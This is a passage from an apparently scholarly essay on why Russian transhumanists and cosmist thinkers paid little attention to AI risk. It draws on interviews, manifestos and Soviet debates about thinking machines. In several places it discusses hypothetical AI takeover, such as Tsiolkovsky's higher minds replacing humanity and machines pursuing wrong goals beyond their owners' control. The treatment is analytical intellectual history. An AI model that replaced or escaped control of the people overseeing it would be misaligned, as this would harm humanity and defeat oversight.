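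People at the New York congress did talk about risks. Vice reported that the neuroscientist Randal Koene, the movement's science director, told the audience that hackers breaking into uploaded brains would be a "huge problem". The only remedy he could offer was to keep a backup, and the reporter then turned to identity, asking whether someone restored from an old copy would still be the same person. Government spying on people's brains also came up, and like hacking, it is a danger of misuse.

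Two other accounts sound closer to the subject of AI risk. Koene, in *Review of GF2045-2013 in New York*, called the long-term survival of the species and civilisation "paramount" and then asked where humanity wants to go. Robohub complained that the media had ignored Itskov's real purpose, which was to raise concern about science advancing without regard for a possible "loss of humanity". That phrase could mean that people die out or that they stop being humane. The second meaning seems more likely, given how much Itskov talked about spirituality.

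This is more surprising because the congress took place in English-speaking New York, with Kurzweil as a keynote speaker, so a language barrier could hardly have kept the subject out. Somebody may well have raised it during the two days in a conversation that no reporter recorded.

### What the members quarrelled about

Bernstein, who interviewed members in Russian, is the best source for what they argued about among themselves rather than in public manifestos and congresses. She met Pride in June 2013 at the two-room Moscow office of KrioRus, and Batin in July in his office at a former chocolate factory. Two weeks after the New York congress, Itskov's driver took him and Bernstein to a loft behind a series of steel doors. She also talked to Igor Trapeznikov, a supporter of cryonics, to followers of Fedorov, and to an undertaker who offered freezing among his services.

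The movement's main quarrel was between Itskov and the cryonicists, over what makes someone the same person after death. The cryonicists said it was the long-term memories stored in the cortex. So KrioRus sold brain-only preservation for $10,000, compared with $30,000 for the whole body, and strict cryonicists considered the cheaper option more advanced. Pride's assistant had his father's brain frozen, and a priest who didn't know this buried the rest of the body.

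Itskov thought cryonics preserved the wrong thing. He described the soul to Bernstein as a database of many reincarnations, which passes its experience to a central database before a new life begins. He also argued, on practical grounds, that a frozen brain would need a new body anyway, so it made sense to work on the body and the method of transfer first.

Most cryonicists didn't object to living in Bodies A and B, but they did object to Body D, the hologram. Batin said that Itskov, like a Buddhist, wanted to "exit" from life, only into a computer. Another transhumanist told Bernstein a story from Itskov's camp about a man who dissolved into a rainbow, leaving the others to gather what remained of him in a paper towel. The joke, like the rest of the quarrel, is about whether the person survives the change.

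Trapeznikov's view of the body fits this pattern. He told Bernstein that the body is a car and the personality is its driver. This comparison works well for health and survival, but it leaves out machines that act on their own. In a coma, he said, the car stops, and a tow truck takes it to the junkyard unless the driver has relatives who believe in cryonics. He described most people as drunk or childish drivers who wreck the car by the age of 50 or 60, while yogis look after it.

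Another dispute did concern humanity as a whole. Shchukin and Pavel Luksha, a Moscow business school professor who was also on the list of experts, later founded a group promoting the "NeuroNet", a kind of collective consciousness in which minds could merge. In Kuchinov's interview *Anya Bernstein*, Bernstein says that the founders cared more about the survival of humanity than that of the individual, and that the transhumanists rejected the idea for this reason. The transhumanists wanted to go on existing as themselves. So people in the movement could picture a powerful mind that was not a human individual, and it bothered them because they would dissolve in it.

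Bernstein also offers what may be the simplest explanation of why AI risk didn't come up. She told Kuchinov that in a year and a half of fieldwork she heard nothing concrete about the political system the transhumanists wanted, and found that they didn't think especially hard about the future at all. They said that unless someone defeats ageing, everyone now alive is certain to be dead within a hundred years, so people have to avoid dying before they can think about the future.

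On those terms, AI risk looks small. Ord's figure of about one in ten over the next hundred years matters to people only if they think they have a good chance of living that long, or if they care about those who come afterwards. The transhumanists certainly hoped to live that long, but Bernstein noticed that they also took stability for granted. They assumed that there would be electricity, servers to hold their digitised minds and someone to top up the liquid nitrogen. People who assumed all this were unlikely to question whether humans would still be in charge.

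### The alarm came from the church

In Russia, the people who warned loudly that artificial beings might take humanity's place were mostly the movement's opponents. Vsevolod Chaplin, the Orthodox spokesman, voiced his fear of "human bio-robots" in the same month as the New York congress. According to Bernstein, he saw them as a threat from the West and grouped them with same-sex marriage and euthanasia. He wanted resistance to them to become a national idea for Russia, whereas Itskov wanted artificial bodies to become one.

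In January 2014 Pride and some fellow cryonicists debated a group of Orthodox opponents led by Father Vitaliy Utkin, a regional church spokesman. Utkin said that the transhumanists were ready to give up being human, and asked where improving someone's health ends and making them posthuman begins. "There is no border," Pride answered. She said that people with artificial limbs, transplanted kidneys or artificial hearts are still human, and that someone whose entire body was artificial except for the brain would be too.

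Pride's answer is about how much of a human being can be replaced while leaving the same person. It keeps the brain in place, so it has no bearing on a machine that has its own mind. Utkin's reply was also about whether the person stays the same. He said that the person who woke up would not be the one who died but a golem, the mud figure that magic brings to life in Jewish legend. When a woman in the audience shouted at Pride that she wanted a monster, he smiled and said, "My Mom!" Villagers near the KrioRus storage site had already told the police that they were afraid of zombies and wanted the bodies buried.

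Chaplin's bio-robots are probably the closest thing in these exchanges to a machine uprising, though they were altered humans. The church may have made AI risk a less attractive subject. Moscow transhumanists who kept hearing from priests that machines would replace people may have dismissed the idea as religious obscurantism, a charge Batin was quick to make, but there is no direct evidence that any of them did.

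Some critics who held no church post had similar fears. Cheremnykh and Gubanov cite Francis Fukuyama's view that transhumanism would turn humanity into an appendage of its technology. They respond by distinguishing a "posthuman", whose nature differs from ours, from a "neohuman", who keeps the human essence in an artificial body. They are confident that humanity will choose to become neohuman and not allow itself to disappear. Their response again treats disappearance as something people might do to themselves by changing too much.

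### The leaders since then

Medvedev is the only one of the four leaders with a recent text in which AI is the adversary. *Humans First* (Medvedev 2025), a talk he gave to a Russian sociology conference in March 2025, proposed an urgent project to find people with exceptional minds and make them superintelligent. He said Russia's national idea should be to strengthen natural intelligence as an alternative to strong AI. He mentioned the ban on thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* and predicted that the question of "who will win, the human or the machine" would be on the agenda in 10 to 15 years.

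He ranked the problems of AI by how much people discuss them. He said people discuss whether chatbots and calculators will make schoolchildren think less well, and they talk a great deal about office jobs. They hardly ever ask whether AI will replace the members of the Academy of Sciences, and they mention only in passing, as a joke, whether it will replace the heads of states and corporations. This last question is about who governs, so it goes well beyond the usual worry about jobs.

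Medvedev's argument for enhancement starts from the difficulty of understanding how people and societies think. He says Cantor, Turing and Gödel went mad trying, so the researchers who try next will have to be cleverer than any human so far. If nobody creates such researchers, he says, people will have to leave the task to AI, and "nothing good" will come of that.

Medvedev's talk comes close to AI risk concern as defined here but falls short. The contest between human and machine sounds like such concern, and so does the prospect of AI in place of presidents. But he ends by naming the alternative he wants to avoid, a strong AI that belongs to Meta, Google and Microsoft and works towards *their* goals. That AI does what its owners want. He fears that foreign companies will have it, and he doesn't explain how a machine might come to pursue goals that nobody gave it.

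Medvedev's view of AI has changed considerably since 2008. In the article he wrote with Pride that year, strong AI was one of the great achievements to come, and people would absorb parts of it into their own minds. In his 2025 talk, it was a rival, and people had to improve themselves to compete with it. He had already made almost the same proposal in a 2024 conference paper with M. A. Ivanchenko, which is listed in the talk's bibliography. But the same remedy for dangerous or disruptive technology appears in the manifesto, the 2008 article and the 2025 talk: improving human beings. Medvedev admits that creating a superintelligent elite would be risky and frightening, but he does not discuss how anyone would control it.

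There is less evidence about the others. In a 2026 ForkLog interview, Pride still held to the old aim of improving people. Itskov's latest available statement is the 2017 article. No statement about AI by Itskov or Batin from 2023 or later has been found, so their present views are unknown.

Batin did change his mind about something else. In 2013 he told Bernstein that the movement needed biology and could do without the social sciences. Bernstein told Kuchinov that about four years later Batin was defining transhumanism as a search for forms of cooperation. She thought he had begun to speak the language of Fedorov. A leader's outlook could change that much within a few years, which is a reason not to read the documents of 2012 as anyone's settled opinion.

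### What manifestos and interviews can miss

Russia 2045's leaders probably left concerns about AI out of their programme because they didn't see it as a threat, or didn't think of it at all. Fear of putting off sponsors is a less convincing explanation. The movement openly wanted the attention of the state and of business, but its leaders were quite willing to frighten people. They warned that civilisation might collapse by mid-century and offered artificial bodies as part of the solution. They could have used the threat of AI in the same way, as Medvedev later did when he presented enhanced humans as the answer to it.

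The surviving documents also over-represent the leaders. Much of the movement's activity took place on websites and social media, where ordinary members could have worried about AI for years without their concerns appearing in a programme or a philosophy journal.

Bernstein's interviews go beyond the official texts, but they have their own bias. KrioRus was one of her first contacts and introduced her to the followers of Fedorov, so she met a particular Moscow network and mainly its most visible people. She began in the summer of 2013, when Bostrom's paper was about a year old. She was studying the body, death and religion, and people tend to talk about what an interviewer asks. Nobody in her 2015 article mentions AI escaping human control, but she doesn't seem to have asked about it.

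Alexey Turchin's case shows how easily work on AI risk could be overlooked. He wrote and translated on the subject and was vice-president of Batin's foundation. The notes to Kuchinov's interview list a book that he and Batin wrote together, *Futurology: 21st Century: Immortality or Global Catastrophe?* But when Bernstein mentions Turchin in the conversation, he cites his opinion that capitalism will never deliver immortality, not his work on AI risk.

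## What cosmist texts say about progress and extinction

Russian transhumanists liked to quote the cosmists. Pride told Bernstein that "our scientist Tsiolkovsky" wanted people to live for a thousand years, and Itskov claimed that Tsiolkovsky had anticipated the hologram body. If cosmism made its readers too confident in progress to fear AI, that confidence should be easy to find in the texts. Tsiolkovsky's writings express plenty of confidence in progress, but Fedorov's express much less.

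### Fedorov's blind force

Sarah Young (2013) writes in *Russian Thought Lecture 9 Nikolai Fedorov and the Utopia of the Resurrected* that Fedorov traced every social, economic and political problem to death. He blamed death on nature, a "blind force" that unintentionally breaks living things into scattered particles. He thought people die because they submit to this force and will go on dying until they take charge of it. Chepurin and Dubilet connect this idea to the great droughts and famines of the late nineteenth century, which convinced Fedorov that people had to study nature as a "death-bearing force" and find technical remedies.

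Fedorov wanted people to take charge of the weather, the composition of matter and even the courses of the planets. Jonathan Ratcliffe's *Uncommon Tasks*, in The Latecomer, describes the huge energy towers that Fedorov imagined in the Pamir Mountains. They would regulate the climate, protect the Earth from cosmic forces and let people steer it through space like a ship. He thought such powers would also let people collect the particles of their ancestors and put them back together.

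Fedorov considered resurrecting the dead a duty, because the living owe their lives to them. Russian has two words for resurrection, *voskresenie* and *voskreshenie*, which Medzibrodszky, in a thesis on Fedorov, translates as passive and active resurrection. Medzibrodszky considers the difference crucial to Fedorov's teaching. Fedorov wanted the active kind, in which people do the work, and wrote that "Christ showed us what was to be done, but not how."

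Fedorov thought the main obstacle was that people didn't behave as one family. In his view, this "unbrotherly" condition caused the world's conflicts and wasted its knowledge, because the learned had no common aim and put their efforts into the wrong things. He predicted that if technology went on serving the comfort of the living, society would become a "pornocracy" ruled by lust and animal instinct. He therefore rejected the ordinary idea of progress and held that better machines would do no good until people agreed on what to use them for.

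### Tsiolkovsky's crowded universe

Tsiolkovsky, who had studied for three years in the library where Fedorov worked, was far more optimistic. In *The Will of the Universe* (1928), he estimates that the known universe contains at least a million billion planets suitable for advanced life. He argues that some must have matured long before the Earth, and that their inhabitants learned to travel between the stars, eliminated the primitive life on other planets and settled their own descendants there. In his view, nearly every planet therefore starts with perfect inhabitants and skips the suffering of evolution. The Earth is one of the few exceptions, but he expects its bad period to last no more than a thousandth as long as its good one.

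He considers the objection that planets and suns explode. He replies that higher beings foresee a planet's explosion hundreds of years ahead and move somewhere safe, and that new suns light up to replace those that burn out. He calls even death an illusion, because a dead person's atoms notice nothing until they become part of another living being, which will almost certainly be a happy one.

The two best-known cosmists, Tsiolkovsky and Fedorov, disagree almost completely about how great a loss human extinction would be, which is the question that matters most for existential risk. Tsiolkovsky knew that the universe could destroy the Earth and everyone on it, and he wanted people to be able to leave, but he thought of such a loss as local. This is close to the attitude that Moynihan dates to the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, when people accepted that a planet could perish but assumed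 that others were inhabited. Fedorov believed that the rest of the universe was lifeless and that humanity had a mission to fill it, so if humanity died out, nobody would take its place.

Vernadsky's main contribution was the noosphere, a term he shared with the French Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin for human thought as a force that transforms the whole planet. Coeckelbergh (2025), in a review of Michel Eltchaninoff's *Lenin Walked on the Moon*, compares it with the Anthropocene, the proposed name for an age in which people alter the Earth's geology, and notes that Vernadsky expected fantastic possibilities from the noosphere. Krasnikov associates the idea with internationalism and rational world government. Although the power to transform a planet includes the power to ruin it, a reader could conclude that humanity's growing power is a natural stage in the planet's history and no cause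 for alarm.

### How cosmism could make AI look safe

Tsiolkovsky directly contradicts the orthogonality thesis. Mature beings are reasonable, he wrote, and "if they are reasonable, they will not do evil to themselves". He believed that every atom returns to life again and again, so any suffering left in the universe will eventually happen to the atoms that make up a being who is happy now. An intelligent being that understood this would want to abolish suffering everywhere, out of self-interest. The argument should also apply to an intelligent machine, because a machine also consists of atoms. It requires atoms to have feelings and interests of their own, which few people today would accept.

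Even if the argument worked, it would not make such a machine safe for humans. Tsiolkovsky's higher beings abolish suffering by getting rid of the creatures that suffer. In *Citizens of the Universe*, he says they should do this without cruelty, by stopping the imperfect from reproducing. In *The Cosmic Philosophy*, he asks why the higher planets haven't already put an end to "our miserable life" and replaced it with their own. If the higher beings were machines, this would be a fairly standard account of an AI catastrophe, in which a far more intelligent mind replaces humanity for reasons it considers good. Tsiolkovsky approved of the replacement because he identified with the higher beings. Transhumanists who expected to become higher beings could read him without alarm for the same reason.

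The cosmists' faith in common effort could also reassure people. Much of the danger from a new technology comes from rivals who neglect safety to get ahead, and a united humanity would not have this rivalry. Tsiolkovsky thought unity would come "relatively soon". He expected an elected council and a president to govern the Earth, and then similar bodies to govern the solar system and the Milky Way, because "reason demands it". Someone who expected this could reasonably believe that people would keep control of whatever they built. Fedorov is less reassuring, since he thought humanity lacked unity.

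Both men also saw technology mainly as protection against danger. Fedorov was afraid of drought, decay and human division, and his towers were part of his solution. Tsiolkovsky listed disease, war, earthquakes and harmful insects among the Earth's troubles and expected reason to remove them. A reader used to thinking this way would probably see AI first as help against ageing and death. Pride and Medvedev's proposal to let an AI manage nanomachines across the planet resembles Fedorov's towers, although that doesn't prove they got the idea from him.

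Tsiolkovsky also had a consoling view of disasters. He wondered why higher beings, if they exist, hadn't prevented the war of 1914, and suggested that only such suffering could have turned people against war. This assumes that humanity survives the disasters it learns from, which people who worry about AI doubt.

### Why a cosmist might worry

Fedorov demanded action because he thought that inertia and the forces of nature led towards disintegration. He criticised his admirer Vladimir Solovyov for expecting a gradual improvement of the human spirit to bring immortality. The philosopher Nikolai Berdyaev thought Fedorov's boldest idea was that people could avoid the Last Judgement by their own efforts. Fedorov took the prophecy of the end of the world as a warning about what would happen if people did nothing, whereas Christians had always assumed that the end would come whatever people did.

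Ratcliffe compares this with longtermism, a recent school of moral philosophy that gives great weight to the distant future. Its supporters believe that no catastrophe is inevitable and that organised effort can prevent the worst ones, including those from AI. Fedorov would have agreed that such effort could work. But he was certain of his goal, while the longtermist William MacAskill wants humanity to spend centuries reflecting before it does anything irreversible. Much of the worry about AI is that a powerful system might pursue the wrong goal very effectively, and Fedorov's confidence in the Common Task would have made that risk harder for him to see.

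Tsiolkovsky predicts that goodness will grow with power, while Aleksandrov, in *Russian cosmism and transhumanism*, says that cosmism as a whole requires it to. He reads cosmism as an ethical teaching that makes new evolutionary abilities depend on spiritual and moral perfection, and he objects to transhumanism because it lacks such a condition. The condition would be unnecessary if power brought goodness with it, so a cosmist who insists on it already accepts much of the orthogonality thesis, at least for human beings, as Itskov did.

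Fedorov's idea of nature as a "blind force" that kills everyone without hating anyone could have prepared readers for the argument about AI risk. Many people dismiss that risk because they think a machine would have to hate humans to harm them. Fedorov's nature is closer to Yudkowsky's optimisation process than to the rebellious robots of science fiction, although an optimisation process has a target and Fedorov's nature has none.

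Nobody seems to have made this connection at the time, and the cosmists wrote little about thinking machines in any case. Vernadsky, who outlived the other two, died in 1945, when electronic computers barely existed. The cosmists mostly mentioned machines in comparisons. Tsiolkovsky says that a watch or a complex automaton has no will of its own, and neither do the figures in a sound film, whose speech and movements depend on whoever made the film. But he immediately says much the same of people, whose limited will comes from the structure of the brain and ultimately from the universe. Fedorov wrote that "the organism is a machine" and that consciousness would return to it once somebody had reassembled it. If so, somebody could presumably also assemble a conscious machine that had never been a person, but Fedorov was writing about how to resurrect the dead.

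Later cosmists wrote when computers existed, but *Russian Cosmism in the ideas and the people* (Gacheva, 2019), a popular introduction by Semenova's daughter, still organises the tradition around active evolution, the noosphere, the regulation of nature and history as a "work of salvation". These ideas would give a reader no particular reason to fear or trust a thinking machine.

### Did the transhumanists inherit it?

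Cosmism can explain the transhumanist movement's lack of concern about AI risk only if it shaped what members believed. Krasnikov, an undergraduate in political science when he wrote his study, compared cosmist and transhumanist ideas to look for a connection. He used the political theorist Michael Freeden's method of separating the core concepts that nearly all followers of an ideology share from the secondary ones that divide them.

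Krasnikov finds four core concepts in cosmism: evolution is unfinished, people can direct it, they can become immortal, and an ideal world lies ahead. He identifies the core of transhumanism as controlled evolution, radical life extension, humanism and "extropy", by which he means optimism about technology and belief in continuous progress. The two movements largely agree about evolution and death but disagree about the future, because the cosmists described a finished ideal and transhumanists expect society to keep changing.

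He concludes that a direct line from cosmism to transhumanism is very hard to trace. He thinks the later, scientific branch of cosmism, in which he includes Tsiolkovsky and Vernadsky, was one of several currents that formed transhumanism, while the religious branch was a dead end. If he is right, transhumanists inherited Tsiolkovsky's optimism but not Fedorov's warnings, which would fit the explanation from cosmism fairly well. But most of the transhumanists he examined were foreigners, such as Bostrom and the philosopher Max More, so his conclusion may not hold for the RTD or Russia 2045. It is also hard to reconcile with the Fedorov circle in Moscow, which kept the religious branch going and was friendly with the local cryonicists.

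Krasnikov's comparison also weakens the explanation. He finds belief in continuous progress at the core of international transhumanism, the same movement in which Bostrom and others came to worry about AI, so the belief evidently doesn't prevent the worry. A narrower difference he noticed is a more promising explanation. The cosmists treated directed evolution as good in itself, while transhumanists also stress the need to control the process and keep it ethical, which makes them at least ready to ask what happens if control fails.

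Eltchaninoff argues that cosmism also influenced transhumanists in California, though Coeckelbergh finds that part of his book underdeveloped. If Eltchaninoff is right, cosmism reached a place where concern about AI did develop, so it is even less likely to explain why that concern didn't develop in Moscow.

The quotations from Tsiolkovsky are poor evidence of his philosophy's influence, because Soviet people could admire him without reading it. Siddiqi (2016), in *Tsiolkovskii and the Invention of 'Russian Cosmism'*, describes a "cultlike devotion" to him that emphasised how early and prescient his ideas were. Pride quoted him to Bernstein just after mentioning space exploration as one of the grand projects Russians were used to. She may have been thinking of him as the father of Soviet rocketry rather than as a philosopher who wrote about happy atoms.

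Of the cosmists' ideas, the belief in common effort seems to have influenced the transhumanists least. Bernstein contrasts Fedorov's universal duty with the outlook of the movement's many libertarians, who treated the self rather like an investment portfolio. The belief also wasn't unique to cosmism. The revolutionary Alexander Bogdanov, whom scholars don't usually count as a cosmist, wanted people to extend each other's lives by exchanging blood, and he died in 1928 after exchanging his own with a sick student. Bernstein does see something of Fedorov in the way KrioRus members froze their own parents, but caring for one's own relatives is very different from trusting humanity to manage its inventions.

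### Cosmism against transhumanism

Some influential Russians regard cosmism as the opposite of transhumanism. In *Russian Cosmism* (The Conversation, 2021), Juliette Faure describes how the Izborsky Club, a conservative think tank founded in 2012, has made cosmism part of a proposed national ideology. The club has about 50 members, including academics, clergy, politicians and former soldiers, and gets some of its funding from the presidential administration. It devoted the November 2020 issue of its journal to contrasting transhumanism, which it describes as a Western project to free individuals from human nature by merging them with machines, with cosmism, which it describes as a Russian quest to make humanity more spiritual and fulfil the biblical promise of resurrection.

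The club's members call their position "technocratic traditionalism" and want an authoritarian state to lead a programme of space exploration, Arctic development and research on improving human abilities. They apply the word "transhumanism" very loosely, to Elon Musk but also to feminism and sustainable development. Their complaint about machines is much like that of the Orthodox clergy, who feared that people would give up their humanity. It does not concern AI acting against its makers.

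How much cosmism influences the Russian state is debatable. Faure mentions that the president of the Constitutional Court, Valery Zorkin, quoted a leading advocate of cosmism in a 2019 speech and called for a turn towards "universal salvation". As early as 1994, a senior official of the Security Council had proposed cosmism as the basis of Russia's national identity. Ratcliffe, arguing against the philosopher Slavoj Žižek, sees no ground for believing that cosmism has any influence on current Russian politics. Faure's examples suggest that this is too sweeping, but they show only that officials have cited cosmism, not that it changed their decisions.

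The club's campaign came too late to explain why the RTD was unconcerned about AI in its early years, but it may have mattered more afterwards. People who see science as a contest with the West are unlikely to welcome an argument for restraint, especially one that foreign transhumanists helped to develop. But Faure's work shows above all how adaptable cosmism is. A cryonics company, an Orthodox circle and an anti-Western think tank have all drawn on the same few authors, so a person's admiration for them is very little guide to what that person thinks of machines.

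### Semenova and the select few

Semenova's refusal to let KrioRus freeze her in December 2014 shows what a committed follower of Fedorov could object to in transhumanism. Her daughter told Bernstein that her mother respected cryonics as one route to immortality, but believed that science would eventually make it available to everyone, not only to "the select cryo-patients". Semenova agreed to leave a DNA sample because she considered that democratic. Pride was disappointed but called the decision noble, and thought Semenova might have accepted a fair, state-run cryonics programme. Bernstein reports that several activists privately regretted her refusal, because they thought freezing the dead was exactly what Fedorov's project required.

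Semenova could refuse because, unlike most transhumanists, she wasn't in a hurry. Bernstein writes that she was just as happy to wait if the general resurrection was centuries away. On Fedorov's assumptions, later generations will bring back everyone who dies during such a delay, but if humanity goes extinct, everyone is lost for good. Ratcliffe cites an estimate that about 117 billion people have ever been born, roughly fourteen times as many as are alive now, and a follower of Fedorov hopes to recover them all.

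So a devoted Fedorovian had an unusually strong reason to be careful with any technology that might end humanity, and could accept a long pause in developing it. Semenova does not appear to have applied this reasoning to AI, but her priorities show that cosmism does not necessarily make people impatient for new technology.

### Did the more cosmist members worry less?

Apparently nobody has measured whether the strength of transhumanists' belief in cosmism is related to how much they worry about AI. Bernstein asked members about death, the body and religion, and Krasnikov compared texts, but neither recorded both attitudes in individual transhumanists, as a test would require.

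The leaders' own statements don't settle whether cosmism explains the lack of concern. Itskov drew more openly on cosmism than the others, and his movement's programme had no place for a machine with a mind of its own. That fits the explanation, but he also saw machines as vessels for people, and the two influences can't be separated in one man. Pride and Medvedev relied more on cognitive science in 2008 and were no more worried about strong AI than he was. Batin moved closer to Fedorov's language after 2013, but there is no recent statement from him about AI to show whether his view of it changed too.

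Counting worried members would hardly show whether cosmism affected concern about AI, even with a complete list. Suppose the movement had 100 active members, half of them strongly cosmist, and only two members who worried about AI. Even if cosmism made no difference, the chance that both belonged to the less cosmist half would be about one in four. It would be better to ask every member how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was, and to ask about Fedorov and Tsiolkovsky separately, because admirers of Tsiolkovsky have a reason to be calm about extinction that admirers of Fedorov lack.

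## What the archives show about Soviet views of thinking machines

Several founders of Russian transhumanism studied in the Soviet Union, where the people who ran AI research denied that a computer could ever think. If the founders kept that belief, they would have had little reason to fear AI. *The Soviet scientific programme on AI* (Kirtchik, 2023) gives the most detailed account of that belief, based on the archives of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, personal papers and published work. Kirtchik concentrates on scientists at the Academy who called their work AI, so her study is good evidence of what they believed but weaker evidence of what Soviet students in general learned.

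### From pseudoscience to official science

The Soviet debate about thinking machines began with cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals, machines and societies, which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener launched in 1948. *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics* (Peters, 2012) reports that a leading literary newspaper called Wiener one of the "charlatans and obscurantists" of capitalism, and that research libraries took his book out of general circulation. The 1954 edition of a Soviet dictionary of philosophy defined cybernetics as a "reactionary pseudoscience" and accused capitalists of wanting to replace living, thinking workers with machines in industry and war.

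Half a century before the RTD existed, then, Soviet writers were warning about machines that replace people. But they attributed the danger to the capitalists who would own the machines, so their fear was about jobs and weapons rather than AI risk. Peters thinks the campaign was motivated more by hostility to America than by anything in cybernetics itself. Kirtchik adds that the campaign did not delay the building of computers, which the state and the military considered a high priority.

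Attitudes to cybernetics changed after Stalin died in 1953. *Soviet Cybernetics* (Flores, 2022) describes an article by Sergei Sobolev, Anatoly Kitov and Alexei Lyapunov as the first favourable coverage of the field in the Soviet scientific press. Within a few years scientists and officials were promoting cybernetics as the science that would help build communism. Peters suggests that it appealed to officials partly because it seemed to offer control over society without Stalin's violence.

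Scientists still had to reconcile cybernetics with Marxism-Leninism, and the view that computers are "tools to think with" eventually won. Kirtchik finds that both enthusiasts for cybernetics and its critics argued for this view, so party philosophers did not force it on everyone else.

### Why a computer could not think

Soviet authors repeated two arguments for the tool view in many books and articles. One was that a computer can calculate and recombine existing patterns but cannot produce a truly new idea or image. Germogen Pospelov, a retired air force general who did more than anyone to establish AI as a field at the Academy, applied this argument to chess in 1985, writing that a chess tournament with a computer is really a tournament between the programmers who put their skill into the programs. The following year, while asking the Academy to support AI research, he told its members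 that AI in the literal sense "does not exist and will not exist".

The chess example has an obvious weakness, because a program can beat the people who wrote it. The programmers supplied the rules and methods but not the winning moves, which they may not understand. This matters for AI risk because people could write every line of a machine's program and still lose control of it by failing to foresee what it does.

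The other argument was that thought is social. A person thinks because countless generations have built up language, tools and culture, so an engineer who copies the workings of a brain is copying the wrong thing. In their foreword to *Cybernetics Expected and Cybernetics Unexpected*, a collection for general readers, Berg, Kol'man and Pekelis (1968) wrote that it is meaningless to speak of intelligence "outside society". In 1977 Yuri Lotman similarly proposed that a theory of AI should start from culture, which he called collective consciousness, and not from the individual mind. Lotman led a school of cultural theorists and was not a party ideologist.

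Faster computers wouldn't refute this argument, so in that respect it is the better of the two. But it explains where human intelligence came from without showing that intelligence has to stay in human bodies. Children also get their language and most of their ideas from other people, yet nobody concludes that they don't think. A machine that learned from everything a society had written would be a difficult case for Lotman's view, since it would have started from culture, as he recommended.

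In the foreword to the 1968 book, Berg and his co-editors also accepted that a machine might write its own programs, correct its own faults, reproduce or even build better versions of itself. They maintained that it would always be carrying out a purpose that a person had put into it. Of all the Soviet claims about machines, this one would do the most to block concern about AI risk, because anyone who accepted it would believe that no machine, however capable, could have goals of its own. But the claim removes the risk only if people put in the purpose they intended, and Yudkowsky's worry was largely that they would fail to do so.

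### Fourteen hundred people and a Portuguese sentence

The physicist and former military intelligence officer Anatoly Mitskevich, who wrote science fiction as Anatoly Dneprov, made the case against thinking machines in a story. In *The Game* (Dneprov, 1961), Professor Zarubin invites all 1,400 delegates at a congress of young Soviet mathematicians to Lenin Stadium in Moscow for a "purely mathematical game" and seats them in rectangles marked on the grass. He gives strings of ones and zeros to a man by the northern stand, who passes each string left, right or to the person behind, depending on its first digits. Other players add their own number to whatever they receive and pass on the result.

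The narrator sits between two teams. He cuts each number to its first four digits and hands it on, and by the third hour he has done this at least seventy times. It is hot, nobody knows what the game is for, and the student next to him, a girl from Saratov, gives up and leaves.

The next day Zarubin asks whether anyone speaks Portuguese. Everyone laughs because nobody does. He then reads out a Portuguese sentence about achieving great goals through small but continuous efforts, and tells the group that they translated it into Russian at the stadium. They had been acting out a Ural, a Soviet computer. The Georgian delegation was the memory unit that held the program, the Ukrainians had the rules of grammar and the Russians had the dictionary. The last word came out as nonsense because somebody had left early. Zarubin argues that since none of them understood what they were doing, even the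 most perfect imitation of thinking is not thinking.

One delegate, Anton Golovin, objects that the players had each behaved like a single neuron. He says nobody claims that a single neuron has thoughts, since thought is the joint product of many neurons. Zarubin replies that in that case the air over the stadium must have been full of "machine superthoughts" that none of the players could know about, and Golovin sits down.

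The philosopher John Searle published a very similar argument in 1980, about a man in a room who follows rules for handling Chinese characters without understanding any of them. *John Searle's Chinese Room, and Its Predecessor*, a conference paper comparing the two, points out that both conclude that computers can't think. Many of Searle's critics have made Golovin's objection, that the understanding might belong to the whole system. Zarubin ridicules this objection without answering it. His reasoning would also prove that brains don't think, because no nerve cell understands Portuguese either.

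Even readers who side with Zarubin have no reason to feel safe from machines. The people in the stadium produced an almost perfect translation, although none of them understood or intended it. With a different program, the same 1,400 people could have calculated a missile's path with no more understanding of what they were doing.

The story probably had little direct influence on the transhumanists. When the philosopher A. L. Dobrokhotov described the plot in an interview decades later, he couldn't remember who had written it, and someone else had to identify it for the interviewers.

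### Ilyenkov's objection

Evald Ilyenkov (1924–79), an unorthodox Marxist philosopher, thought that whether machines would rival human beings was the wrong question. In a 1966 essay with two co-authors, which Kirtchik quotes, he wrote that Western engineers and mathematicians had become entangled in the "man–machine" problem because they didn't know how to state it. He saw it as a social problem about "the relationship between man and man", with machinery in between. On this view, a worker who feels ruled by a machine is being ruled by whoever set it up.

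Someone who accepts this can be very worried about machines and still never arrive at the idea of AI risk, because they will trace every danger back to an owner. The 1954 dictionary entry did so crudely. Medvedev did something similar in his 2025 talk, when he warned about a strong AI owned by foreign companies. He may not have got the idea from Soviet philosophy, though, since critics of capitalism in many countries have said much the same about machines.

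Ilyenkov's reformulation leaves out the possibility that the machine's owners also lose control of it. Social relations explain who builds a machine and why, but once it is running, its behaviour also depends on how it works. He came closer to this possibility in a satirical story, "The mystery of the black box", in which the supreme machine is called Control System. Kirtchik reads it as a warning against submitting human life to an all-embracing logic of efficiency. Although he could imagine a machine with supreme power, Ilyenkov argued in the story that it could not think as people do, because the strict logic of computers is incompatible with human thought, which develops through contradictions.

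### AI as a way to run a seaport

Soviet AI researchers wanted machines to help manage systems that had become too complicated for people. Dmitry Pospelov, a computer scientist who was not related to the general, going by Kirtchik's account, designed "situational management" for large systems such as seaports, cities, corporations and ecosystems. Each of these is unique and includes people with free will. He reasoned that nobody can calculate the best way to run such a system because nobody can write its purpose as a formula.

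Pospelov and the psychologist Veniamin Pushkin developed their approach as an alternative to the General Problem Solver, an American program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. Pospelov and Pushkin complained that the program treated every problem as a maze in which the solver chooses the best of several given paths at each junction, whereas in real life nobody provides the paths. The machine they proposed, the giromat, would build and store a model of its surroundings and work out the possible paths itself.

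In the 1970s and 1980s Pospelov tried to build such models out of words and meanings instead of numbers. For example, his "pseudo-physical logics" represented distance with values such as "very far" and "neither far nor close", as people do when they judge by eye. To describe typical characters and situations he borrowed from Vladimir Propp's analysis of Russian fairy tales. He was working on the serious problem of how to give a machine common sense, though this approach looks eccentric.

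Pospelov had also noticed that people can't fully state what they want from a complex system, which is a central problem in AI risk. He concluded that the machine needed a richer description of the human world, whereas Yudkowsky concluded that a powerful machine might faithfully pursue the wrong goal. Kirtchik reports no sign that Pospelov asked what would happen if the description was incomplete and the machine was in charge.

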